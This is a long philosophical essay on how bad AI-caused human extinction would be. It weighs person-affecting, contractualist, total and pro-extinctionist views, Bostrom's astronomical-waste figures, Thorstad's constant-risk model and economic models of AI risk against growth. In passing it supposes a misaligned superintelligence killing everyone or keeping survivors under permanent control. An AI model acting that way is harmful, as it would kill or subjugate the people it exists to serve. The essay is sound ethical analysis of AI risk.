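If Bob's existence is neutral, extinction is no worse than outcome 3, since Ann has 5 in both. Outcome 3 is better than outcome 2, because Bob gains five units and Ann loses only one. So if extinction were worse than outcome 2, it would also be worse than outcome 3, which it isn't. Extinction is therefore not worse than outcome 2, even though Ann is worse off than in outcome 2 and Bob's absence is supposed to make no difference.

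Bob's absence was supposed to be neutral, but it has cancelled the harm to Ann. This is awkward for an equivalence theorist, because on that view extinction is bad only because it harms people like Ann. The usual reply is that when different people exist in the outcomes, one outcome can be worse than a second, and the second worse than a third, without the first being worse than the third. Some philosophers defend this, but most people assume otherwise.

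Person-affecting views also make our duties depend on whether a future person is the same person as someone alive today, and Elliott Thornley uses this to argue against them. In a standard thought experiment, surgeons put each half of a person's brain into a different body, and two people wake up who both remember the earlier life. Philosophers disagree about whether either is the original person. If both are new, a person-affecting view may treat their existence as optional, but if one is the original, that person's welfare matters now. It seems odd that our duties should depend so heavily on the answer. A defender can reply that hardly any real decisions about AI involve such cases, though digital copies of minds could one day make them common.

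### Could everyone object to the risk?

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion about extinction from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory of right and wrong. On that theory, an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it could face a reasonable objection from some individual. In 2017 she considered four reasons why causing human extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent people from being born.
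- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or early death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

She argues that only pain, early death and trauma give an individual grounds for objecting to extinction. People who are never born have no standpoint from which to object, and neither does civilisation, since it isn't a person. She concludes that extinction is not wrong if nobody suffers any unwanted harm.

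Critics reply that nothing in the basic idea of contractualism excludes possible people. If existing can be good for someone, perhaps each possible person has a claim to exist. But refusing such a claim leaves nobody worse off. The reply also implies that every couple who decide against having another child are refusing someone's claim and need a good enough reason to do so.

Contractualism is a theory about what people may do to one another. An AI that kills everyone may be no more capable of acting wrongly than an earthquake is, but its makers can act wrongly, so the theory applies to them. Each person could object to a principle that let companies impose a serious risk of death on everyone without their consent, and could do so without taking a view on whether the universe would be worse without people.

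### Ninety-nine per cent or a hundred?

The most influential case for a further loss comes from Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

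In a world of eight billion people, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion, and the larger war would also kill the remaining 80 million. If only deaths matter, the step from peace to the smaller war is 99 times as bad as the step from the smaller war to extinction. Parfit thought the second step was worse because 80 million survivors could rebuild. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. He compared the whole possible history of civilisation to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

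Parfit's comparison may not apply to every AI catastrophe, because he assumed that the survivors would be free to recover. An AI that killed 99 per cent of humanity and kept the rest under permanent control might destroy most of what he hoped to save.

Parfit named two groups who would agree with him for different reasons. One group is classical utilitarians, who accept the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being. Their premises are that each good life adds value, that it adds as much no matter who lives it or when, and that future lives would be good on balance. If humanity would otherwise have a long future, it follows that the loss of those future lives would be worse than the deaths of everyone killed.

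The standard objection to the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If only total wellbeing matters, for any population of people with excellent lives, a sufficiently large population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Some utilitarians accept this conclusion, but Parfit tried to avoid it by supposing that within any one period there is an upper limit to the value that extra happiness can add.

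He found that this led to another problem. The badness of suffering can't have a similar limit, since one more person in agony is just as bad however many others are suffering. Imagine an enormous population on many planets, nearly all of them far better off than people today, in which one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. As the population grows, the total suffering keeps rising but the value of everyone else's happiness does not, so eventually it would be better if nobody existed. Yet if the same people lived one group after another, ten billion in each century, their existence would be very good, because the limit would apply separately to each century. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion and rejected the view that led to it.

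He acknowledged that he never found a theory that avoided all of these problems. But the claim that extinction involves a further loss requires only that good future lives make the world better to some extent. This is compatible with many ways of adding up the value of those lives, not only the total view.

### What else would end with the last person?

Parfit's other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. They care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they think the highest achievements in these areas lie in the future. Parfit expected the greatest progress in non-religious ethics, which he thought people had studied systematically only since about 1960. People who hold this view think knowledge and beauty are good in themselves, so unproved theorems would matter even if nobody were left to want the proofs. Parfit did not argue for that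 premise here, and someone who thinks that only experiences can be good will reject it.

Samuel Scheffler starts instead with what people value now. He argues that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. It would be hard to understand someone who claimed to value friendship but didn't care whether any friendships would exist next year. Singing, jokes, family celebrations and acts of kindness all depend on human beings, so anyone who values them has a reason to want humanity to continue. Scheffler also thinks many of our activities would seem pointless if we knew humanity would soon end.

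One objection is that humanity will die out eventually, so wanting these things to last can't give us a reason to prevent extinction as such. James Lenman argued in 2002 that, from an impersonal point of view that favours no particular time, it is hard to say why later extinction should be better than sooner. Scheffler's argument can withstand this objection because it depends on what living people care about, not on an impersonal point of view. Wanting a friendship to last is reasonable even though both friends will die. But for the same reason, the argument may not persuade someone who has stopped caring, and it would be weaker if an AI changed what people cared about before letting them die out.

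The argument Frick favours depends less on our attachments. He holds that humanity has final value, as great works of art, cultures and natural wonders do. We should be disposed to preserve things with this kind of value, as we would a species or a language, rather than make as many copies as possible. Frick can therefore agree with Parfit that killing the last 1 per cent would be much worse than the number of deaths alone would make it, without thinking that a population of a trillion would be better than one of a billion. He adds that we have reason to want humanity to flourish, not just survive, and that the case for survival would probably no longer hold if future lives were not worth living.

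Fanciullo argues that any such extra value eventually conflicts with the welfare of the people concerned. He imagines a future in which every life is just barely not worth living, then makes the lives just barely worth living, one at a time. To use our own numbers, suppose there are 1,000 future lives, each worth either −1 or +1, and humanity's existence adds 100. With 540 bad lives and 460 good ones, total welfare is −80. Adding 100 gives +20, so it would be better if humanity continued, even though most people would have been better off never living. Frick could say that the extra value counts only when total welfare isn't negative. But then improving a single life slightly could add the full 100, which looks arbitrary. Fanciullo concludes that the welfare of future lives alone should explain why extinction is bad.

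Frick might answer that humanity's final value grows gradually as people's lives improve, rather than appearing all at once. He might also accept that this value can outweigh a small amount of bad welfare, just as people make sacrifices to save a cathedral. Either reply complicates his view, but Fanciullo's cases involve lives that are barely better or worse than not living. On both Fanciullo's view and Frick's, it would be a loss if an AI destroyed a future in which most people would have lived well.

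It is also unclear what has this value. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that most people think of humanity as just all the people who are alive. They seem to have in mind something more like a corporate body, which exists independently of its members. This is important for Frick, because the comparison with art makes sense only if there is one thing to preserve. If "humanity" means only a large number of individuals, it may have no value beyond the value of each of them.

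Hans Jonas, a German-American philosopher, thought that human existence makes morality possible. As far as we know, humans are the only creatures who can take responsibility for what they do. If they disappeared, no one would be left to choose something because it was right. Jonas concluded that our first duty is to do nothing that would make future human life impossible.

Many critics object that Jonas derives a duty from a fact. Only people can be responsible, but it doesn't follow that there ought to be responsible beings, any more than the fact that only doctors can cure diseases shows that there ought to be diseases for them to cure. Jonas answered with the example of a newborn baby, whose mere existence seems to create a duty for somebody to look after it. The example is powerful, but because the baby already exists, it supports a duty to care for existing people, while Jonas needed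 a duty to make sure that there will be more of them.

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard think we owe it to the dead to ensure that humanity survives (Fanciullo also describes this view). They argue that past people made great sacrifices for future generations, and that those sacrifices will have been worthwhile only if those generations exist and live well. It isn't obvious that this creates a duty. If a stranger plants an orchard for your grandchildren, you might still reasonably decide to have no children, although it would be wrong to burn the orchard down for no reason.

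### Would an empty world be better?

Benatar argues for pro-extinctionism from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. When someone exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no corresponding disadvantage. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, that people should stop having children, and that a world without people would be better.

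Critics ask why the absence of pain and the absence of pleasure should be treated differently. If the absence of pain can be good with nobody there to enjoy it, perhaps the absence of pleasure can be bad with nobody there to miss it. Benatar replies that his asymmetry explains judgements most people already make. For example, he says we think it wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly, but see nothing wrong with not creating a child who would be happy. We also feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country, but don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

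However, the earlier suggestion that we should make people's lives go well if they exist, but don't have to create them, also explains many of those judgements, and it doesn't imply that every life is a harm. Benatar accepts that, on his version, a life of pure bliss except for a single pinprick would be worse than never existing, which most people find incredible.

Other pro-extinctionists point to the actual harms in human life, such as poverty, torture, slavery, depression and chronic pain, all of which would end with humanity. But these harms don't show that the lives containing them are bad overall. Parfit distinguished suffering in a life worth living from suffering in a life that isn't, and most people who suffer at times are still glad to be alive. A pro-extinctionist can reply that people overestimate how well their lives go, or that no amount of happiness for some can make up for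 extreme suffering by others. The second reply would support preferring an empty world even if nearly everyone were happy.

Environmental pro-extinctionists believe that humans do so much damage to animals and ecosystems that the earth would be better off without them. An AI takeover might not give these pro-extinctionists what they want, because a machine like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would consume forests and oceans along with people. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", wants people to stop having children and opposes any method that would make them suffer or shorten their lives.

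Most pro-extinctionists reject killing. Benatar distinguishes a "dying-extinction", in which people stop reproducing, from a "killing-extinction", and accepts only the first. Simon Knutsson, in a draft paper on acts that might lead to extinction, similarly restricts himself to moderate ones such as research and advocacy. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmentalist group that has called for exterminating humanity with engineered diseases.

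Most pro-extinctionists may be unable to consistently oppose a violent AI takeover. If future suffering outweighs everything good about the future, preventing it might seem to justify eight billion deaths. Pro-extinctionists can avoid this conclusion by holding that people have rights against being killed, which a better result doesn't override, or that the interests of people who already exist have special weight. Someone who only adds up good and bad consequences can't give either reply. They could still argue that attempts to kill everyone would probably fail and leave the survivors worse off, but that argument is weak if a superintelligence would succeed.

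### What the deaths of eight billion people establish

A violent takeover would kill more than eight billion people who want to go on living. We can conclude that this would be terrible, and that it would be wrong to expose people to a serious risk of it, without settling the disputes about the total view, possible people or the value of humanity. Parfit, Narveson, Finneron-Burns and Benatar can all agree on this much. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

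In this part of the case, extinction is bad because it would kill everyone alive. An AI disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would then be 99 per cent as bad, apart from any extra suffering from knowing that nobody would survive. Someone who relies on this reasoning therefore has no special reason to put extinction ahead of other disasters that could kill billions. They must also count the benefits AI could bring to people alive today, including any lives it might save.

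This part of the case covers painless killing if death harms those who die, as most people believe, but it doesn't cover voluntary extinction. If an AI honestly persuaded people to have no children and looked after the last of them well, nobody would die early, and only a further-loss view could explain why that would be a catastrophe.

There are also cases in which people die early and lose nothing overall. Suppose an AI offered everyone ten years of very good life followed by a painless death, and everyone freely accepted. Suppose also that these ten years would benefit each person more than all the years they could otherwise expect. Their deaths would then give us no reason to call the deal a disaster, so anyone who still thinks it is one must be counting something other than its effects on the people who died.

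## How much does the argument depend on a very large future?

On the total view, the loss from extinction includes every good life that would otherwise have followed, so its size depends on how many there would have been. Some estimates of that number are so large that the eight billion people now alive hardly affect the total.

### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each, it could support 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived a hundred years, every second of delay in settling it would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives.

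Despite the loss from delay, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about whether space settlement ever happens than about how soon. If a settled universe would last a billion years, a year's delay loses only a billionth of its value, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years. Because "astronomical waste" originally referred to the loss from delay, some writers call the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes" instead, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Astronomical waste*.

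Bostrom's later estimates vary with where people could live and whether they would be biological or digital. A billion people living on earth at any one time for a billion years would make 10¹⁶ lives. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the number of biological lives in the reachable universe at about 10³⁵, and the number of digital lives at 10⁵⁸ or more. For the digital figure, he estimated that computers built from all the reachable matter could perform 10⁸⁵ operations. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a century lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds. Dividing the first number by the other two gives about 3 × 10⁵⁸ lives.

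Suppose a project would lower the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰, far too little to measure. If 10⁵⁸ future lives are at stake, the project would save 10³⁸ lives in expectation. Even if that estimate of future lives has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, the expected number saved is still 10²⁶. Saving everyone now alive, with certainty, would mean 8 × 10⁹ lives. On these numbers, almost any reduction in the risk outweighs almost anything else people could do.

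### What the multiplication assumes

The calculation depends on the total view, or something close to it, and on future lives being good on balance. A person-affecting view leaves out nearly all of the 10⁵⁸ lives. On Frick's view, extinction is a great loss, but the size of that loss doesn't depend on how many future lives would be lost.

The calculation also depends on counting lives equally whenever they are lived. Economists often discount the future, and at a rate of 1 per cent a year, a life lived a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth as much as one lived today. Most philosophers who discuss the question think people shouldn't count for less because they are born later.

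The largest estimate also assumes that digital people could have lives worth living and would count as much as biological people. Both claims are disputed, but the argument depends on them less than one might expect, because without digital people there could still be 10³⁵ lives, or 10¹⁶ if nobody ever leaves the earth. Even the smaller number is more than a million times the present population.

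Maximising expected value is harder to accept. Someone might have to choose between saving a million people for certain and lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰. The second option has 10³² times the expected value, although it will almost certainly make no difference to anyone. Many people take this as evidence against the rule. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody could know whether a project lowers the risk by one part in 10²⁰ or raises it by that much.

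Defenders can answer that people who worry about AI aren't talking about minute probabilities. If the risk is 10 per cent, a serious international effort might reduce it by whole percentage points. This is a good answer for governments, but it doesn't show that the huge numbers should decide what to do when the probabilities really are minute.

The last assumption is that humanity would survive for a very long time if it got through the present danger. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* describes a cautious-looking estimate by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He gave humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of lasting another billion years and, if it did, at least a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100 trillion. Together these imply an expected future of at least 10 billion years. But if the risk of extinction were the same in every century, it would have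 to be about one in two million or lower for humanity to have even a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. People who think AI is dangerous usually put this century's risk many thousands of times higher.

### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad developed this point into a criticism of the whole argument in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model, humanity faces the same extinction risk *r* in every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

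*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the expected value of the future is 0.8*v*/0.2, or 4*v*. That is the value of only four centuries, even though there is no limit to how long humanity might last.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The risk falls by *fr*. Surviving this century is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is the extra chance of surviving multiplied by what survival is worth:

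*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

With *r* at 20 per cent and *f* at 10 per cent, this century's risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent. The value of the future rises from 4*v* to 0.82 × 5*v*, or 4.1*v*, a gain of a tenth of a century's value. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only *v*.

The result does not depend on the risk *r*. A higher risk gives us more to reduce, but it also makes later centuries less likely to happen, and the two effects cancel exactly. Arguing that humanity is in great danger in order to strengthen the case for action may therefore weaken the claim that its future is vast. In Thorstad's model, a larger gain would require lowering the risk in later centuries too. Halving it permanently, from 20 to 10 per cent, would raise the value of the future from 4*v* to 9*v*.

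One could object that later centuries might be worth more than this one. If humanity spread through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupied, and perhaps the value of each century, would grow with the cube of time. With the same 20 per cent risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then add about 60*v*. That gain is large but far below the astronomical numbers, because the risk compounds every century, so the chance of surviving eventually falls faster than the value of each century grows.

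### A short dangerous period

The usual reply is that risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to protect itself, and risk may fall sharply once this period ends. The table gives the gain from cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth, depending on how long the period lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards.

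| Risk per century afterwards | Dangerous period ends after this century | Dangerous period lasts 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1% | 2*v* | 0.13*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 3*v* |
| One in a million | 20,000*v* | 288*v* |

A fall in the risk per century to 1 per cent would be remarkable, but even then, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add only two centuries' worth of value. The gain is astronomical only if the risk soon becomes extremely small and stays that way for a very long time.

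The risk might fall that far if people settled many planets, because the settlements would be hard to destroy at once, although a hostile superintelligence could perhaps follow people anywhere. Increasing wealth might also reduce the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that growth first makes the world more dangerous and later makes people rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), where p(doom) means the probability of an AI catastrophe, points out that this depends on people recognising the risk and coordinating their response. An AI that had taken control with fixed goals might go on increasing consumption even after the side effects became dangerous.

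Many people who worry about AI expect a well-designed superintelligence to end the dangerous period, perhaps by preventing wars or stopping engineered diseases. If they are right, the arrival of superintelligence could matter more than any other event. But this reply to Thorstad also assumes that a system powerful enough to remove nearly all other risks would remain safe for millions of years.

Thorstad's opponents don't need to be confident of that forecast. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the risk will fall to one in a million after this century, that possibility alone adds 20*v* to the value of the reduction. So uncertainty about future risk favours them, provided they maximise expected value. But their case then rests mostly on an unlikely future, and people who distrust arguments of that kind have little reason to accept it.

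### If only people now alive count

None of these disputes affects the value of protecting people who are already alive. If a government values preventing one death at $10 million, within the range American agencies use, then reducing the risk of death for 340 million Americans by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $3.4 trillion. That would justify a great deal of safety research without counting anyone born later.

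The case is no longer overwhelming, though. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should adopt only a modified version of his conclusion. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years from each living person. He thought preventing extinction would then be very important, but comparable in importance to fighting poverty and disease.

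The benefits of AI also carry more weight if only living people count. Faster economic growth or a cure for ageing a few decades earlier makes almost no difference when 10⁵⁸ lives are at stake, but living people would receive these benefits as well as bear the risk, so one has to ask how much danger the benefits are worth.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who can use AI for as long as it seems worthwhile and then stop. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

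Each additional year of AI offers 10 per cent more consumption in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. That is worth accepting until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. People reach this point as they become richer, because they already have most of what they want and have more to lose by dying. How soon they reach it depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

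- With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner uses AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer, and accepts a total extinction risk of about 33 per cent.
- With a curvature of 2, well-being has an upper limit however rich people become. The planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent.

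Both planners expect AI to do the same things, but they disagree about how much a very rich person gains from getting even richer.

Jones found that the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also lowers mortality. Suppose everyone has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and AI would halve that chance, raising life expectancy to 200 years. Anyone who wanted to maximise their expected years of life would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate death to get this benefit, even if they had no interest in becoming richer. The curvature of utility from consumption matters much less here, because the benefit is more years of life.

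Growiec and Prettner also compare growth with extinction, but reach a more cautious conclusion. In their main comparison, the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year if AI does not take over. If it does, everyone either dies immediately or enjoys growth of 30 per cent a year forever. They discount future well-being by 3 per cent a year. With a curvature of 1, they calculate that the planner would accept up to a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 per cent, and with 2 it is about one in 87,000.

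Extinction is easier to accept the later it comes. If AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, a planner with a curvature of 1 would still want AI as long as extinction was at least 42 years away. With a curvature of 1.5, extinction would have to be at least 196 years away.

These strict limits come from the assumption that well-being has a maximum and from how close people already are to it, not from a very large future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, everything more than a few centuries away counts for almost nothing. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a minimum at which life is worth nothing, and their results imply that people today have about 47,000 times that minimum. With a curvature of 1.5, people then already have more than 99 per cent of the highest possible well-being, and a year of life is worth over 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six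 times in Jones's example. If people had only 100 times the minimum, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 0.28 per cent. The allowed risk would still be low, but it would be more than twenty times higher without any change in the assumptions about AI.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay for safety if AI development could not be stopped. Even with a curvature of 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. The sacrifice is less severe than it sounds, since with 30 per cent growth the remaining eighth would exceed today's consumption after about seven years. But their conclusion doesn't depend on the 87.5 per cent figure. They estimate that a planner facing risks of about 1 per cent would usually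 still pay at least 10 per cent of consumption, and actual spending is close to zero.

### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within several decades unless something changes.

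He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. A superintelligence that worked as intended could restore everyone to the health of a 20-year-old and keep them there. At that age, in rich countries, roughly 0.07 per cent of people die each year, and if this rate never rose, people could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone would therefore increase life expectancy if:

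(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent. If it would also make life twice as good, the limit rises to 67 per cent.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is an average of 42 years. Few people would exchange the rest of their lives for such a chance. Bostrom acknowledges that most people probably value the tenth extra year more than the thousandth. If the value of a life grows less than proportionally with its length, with a curvature of 0.26, as he assumes in a later model, the limit in the simple case falls from 97 to about 93 per cent. At 0.9 it would be about 30 per cent. (This is the curvature of utility from years of life, so it isn't comparable with the figures for consumption.)

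The simple calculation also ignores how gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can be read as the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the calculation would favour an AI that killed 97 per cent of humanity if the other 3 per cent went on to live for slightly more than 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject this, including most people who care only about those now alive, so a higher average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch. Bostrom's later models include more of what people care about. He also discusses giving extra weight to the worst off, which he thinks usually favours an earlier launch because the old and the sick can't wait as long.

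In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration, although its calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy. In the version posted online for discussion, he adds that judging the best timing overall would require other considerations, including the effect on existential risk from an impersonal point of view.

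### The same forecast, from "now" to "in 29 years"

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence, and it shows how much the answer depends on values. Suppose that launching today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that safety research reduces this risk by 10 per cent a year. At first, a year's delay lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. These two effects nearly cancel out, so for someone who wants to maximise the expected years of life of people now alive, the best delay is only 8.1 months.

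With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the distant years that superintelligence could add matter less, and the best delay before launch becomes 2.6 years. If life after launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best. If extra years and extra quality also have diminishing value, with a curvature of 0.26, the best delay is 1.1 years.

The answer is very different if all that matters is whether humanity has a long future. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. On his approach, one should wait another year if that year of safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than other dangers reduce humanity's chance of surviving. With the same forecast about AI, and other dangers of 0.1 per cent a year, the recommended delay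 is about 29 years, by which time the risk from launching has fallen below 1 per cent. If the other dangers are 0.01 per cent a year, the delay is about 51 years.

| What counts | Best delay, starting from a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|
| Years of life of people now alive | 8.1 months |
| The same, discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| The same, if life after superintelligence is twice as good | None |
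| The same, with diminishing value of extra years and quality | 1.1 years |
| Humanity's survival alone, with other risks at 0.1% a year | About 29 years |

At Bostrom's assumed death rate, about half of the people now alive would die during a 29-year delay. On the total view, lowering the risk from 20 per cent to under 1 per cent far outweighs their deaths if the future is vast. Many of those people could reasonably object, because they would be giving up their only chance of a much longer life so that other people could be born.

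The conflict would be less severe if ordinary medicine could extend life first. Bostrom considers a case where death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, so that far fewer people die during a delay. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50 per cent, where safety research goes fastest just after the system becomes available, this raises the best delay from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Binder's model also suggests that the conflict has limits, since he found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. But he worries that it would be rational for people who care mainly about their own survival to accept more risk than that. If so, better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, because such people could respond by launching sooner.

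## What do transhumanists value, and could superintelligence destroy it?

The very long lives in Bostrom's calculations are among the things transhumanists most want. Transhumanists hold a loose family of views, but according to Nyholm's *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, they all believe that the present human condition is not the best possible and that people should use science and technology to improve human beings themselves. Many hope that superintelligence will speed up this improvement, but some of the best-known warnings that it could kill everyone come from Bostrom, a leading transhumanist. If transhumanists would be glad to see human beings turn into something else, though, they have to explain why being replaced by an AI would be a disaster.

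### Longer lives, better minds and unknown pleasures

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* lists what enhancement might eventually give us or our descendants: healthy lives of unlimited length, far greater intelligence than anyone has today, control over our own emotions, and perhaps entirely new senses or kinds of feeling. Elsewhere, he calls a way of living posthuman if it includes at least one capacity that greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. Someone with an ordinary mind who stayed healthy for 500 years would qualify.

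Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* that some posthuman ways of living would be very worthwhile, and that it could be very good for human beings to become posthuman. The first claim could be true without the second. If a dog turned into a person, the resulting life might be wonderful, but it wouldn't benefit the dog unless the dog survived the change. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2010), an imaginary posthuman writes to a present-day reader as "one of your possible futures". If the reader becomes this posthuman, as the writer hopes, the writer is also "a coming phase of you". Bostrom wants the reader, and not just someone else, to have this life.

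Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* (2005) identifies transhumanism's core value as the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of being. He thinks we know little about what these would be like, just as chimpanzees can't understand what it is like to be human. He suspects that the lives, thoughts and feelings open to human beings are a tiny part of what is possible. Nobody would have to take this opportunity, but ideally everyone should be able to. That requires technological progress, wide access to the results, and a world safe enough for people to go on exploring.

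Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher influenced by Nietzsche, puts even more weight on choice. In passages that Nyholm quotes, he argues that people's bodies and minds differ too much for any detailed account of the good life to hold for everyone. He prizes negative freedom, which here means that nobody stops people from using technology to live as they think best. Transhumanists can therefore agree that enhancement should be available but disagree about what makes a life good.

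### Could we already value things we can't imagine?

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom uses a theory from the American philosopher David Lewis to explain why people who value friendship, music and family should care about goods they can't understand. On this theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it, provided you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. The phrase "want to want" rules out things people crave but wish they didn't, such as cigarettes, for some smokers. Being acquainted with something means grasping what it would be like, as well as knowing facts about it.

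Bostrom thinks some posthuman goods may already be values for us, although our minds are too limited to appreciate them. Similarly, music is already a value for a woman who has never heard it and has no wish to, if full acquaintance with it would make her want to want it, because she already has the disposition to respond that way. If some posthuman goods are values for us in this sense, someone can pursue them without giving up their present values.

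This argument also bears on a disagreement about how to read Bostrom. Sorgner thinks that Bostrom, like Nietzsche, is flexible about values, because Bostrom wants transhumanists to keep revising their beliefs. Nyholm replies that Bostrom seems firmly committed to some values, such as critical thinking and self-improvement, and expects change mainly in our knowledge. Lewis's theory fits Nyholm's reading better, because it implies that we could discover new values without changing our underlying dispositions.

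But the theory shows only that posthuman goods might be values for us, since full acquaintance might instead put us off them. The comparison with music is also imperfect. A woman can hear her first symphony and remain much the same person, but understanding thoughts too complex for any human brain might require a different brain. If she then approves of her new life, we may have learned only what someone with that brain likes. People would also approve of a drug that made them love being drugged. Bostrom could reply that education changes people's minds without corrupting them, but he would then need a way to tell education from corruption.

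In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) thinks the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that posthumanity is better than present humanity, and he rejects Bostrom's defence of the claim that it is. *Transhumanist Values* suggests a weaker reason, that we should find out whether it is better. This supports research and cautious experiments, but not an irreversible change, which would commit people to the result before they knew whether it was good.

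### The same machine as means and threat

Stopping ageing and redesigning the brain are extremely hard problems. Another transhumanist hope is "uploading", or scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run their mind on a computer. A superintelligence might solve these problems in time for people who would otherwise die waiting, which is why delay does so much harm in Bostrom's calculations.

A misaligned superintelligence could also kill everyone before they had a chance to explore anything. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom accepts that there will be setbacks on the way to a posthuman future but says we must avoid an existential catastrophe no matter what. Extinction would take the opportunity he values from everyone, including people who would have declined it. He also worried that technology could destroy these goods even while doing exactly what each user asked.

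### How competition could leave nobody to benefit

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues against the comforting idea that evolution tends to produce better and better forms of life. Even if it continues to produce more complexity and intelligence, it could eliminate everything we care about. His main scenario goes as follows:

1. Uploading becomes possible, and some uploaded people make many copies of themselves.
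2. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules, for example for arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules built to a common standard work together better, so they earn more.
3. Uploads start hiring modules instead of using their own abilities. They buy in arithmetic, then the skill of putting thoughts into words, and eventually decisions about their own lives.
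4. Uploads that still do everything themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time they lose out.
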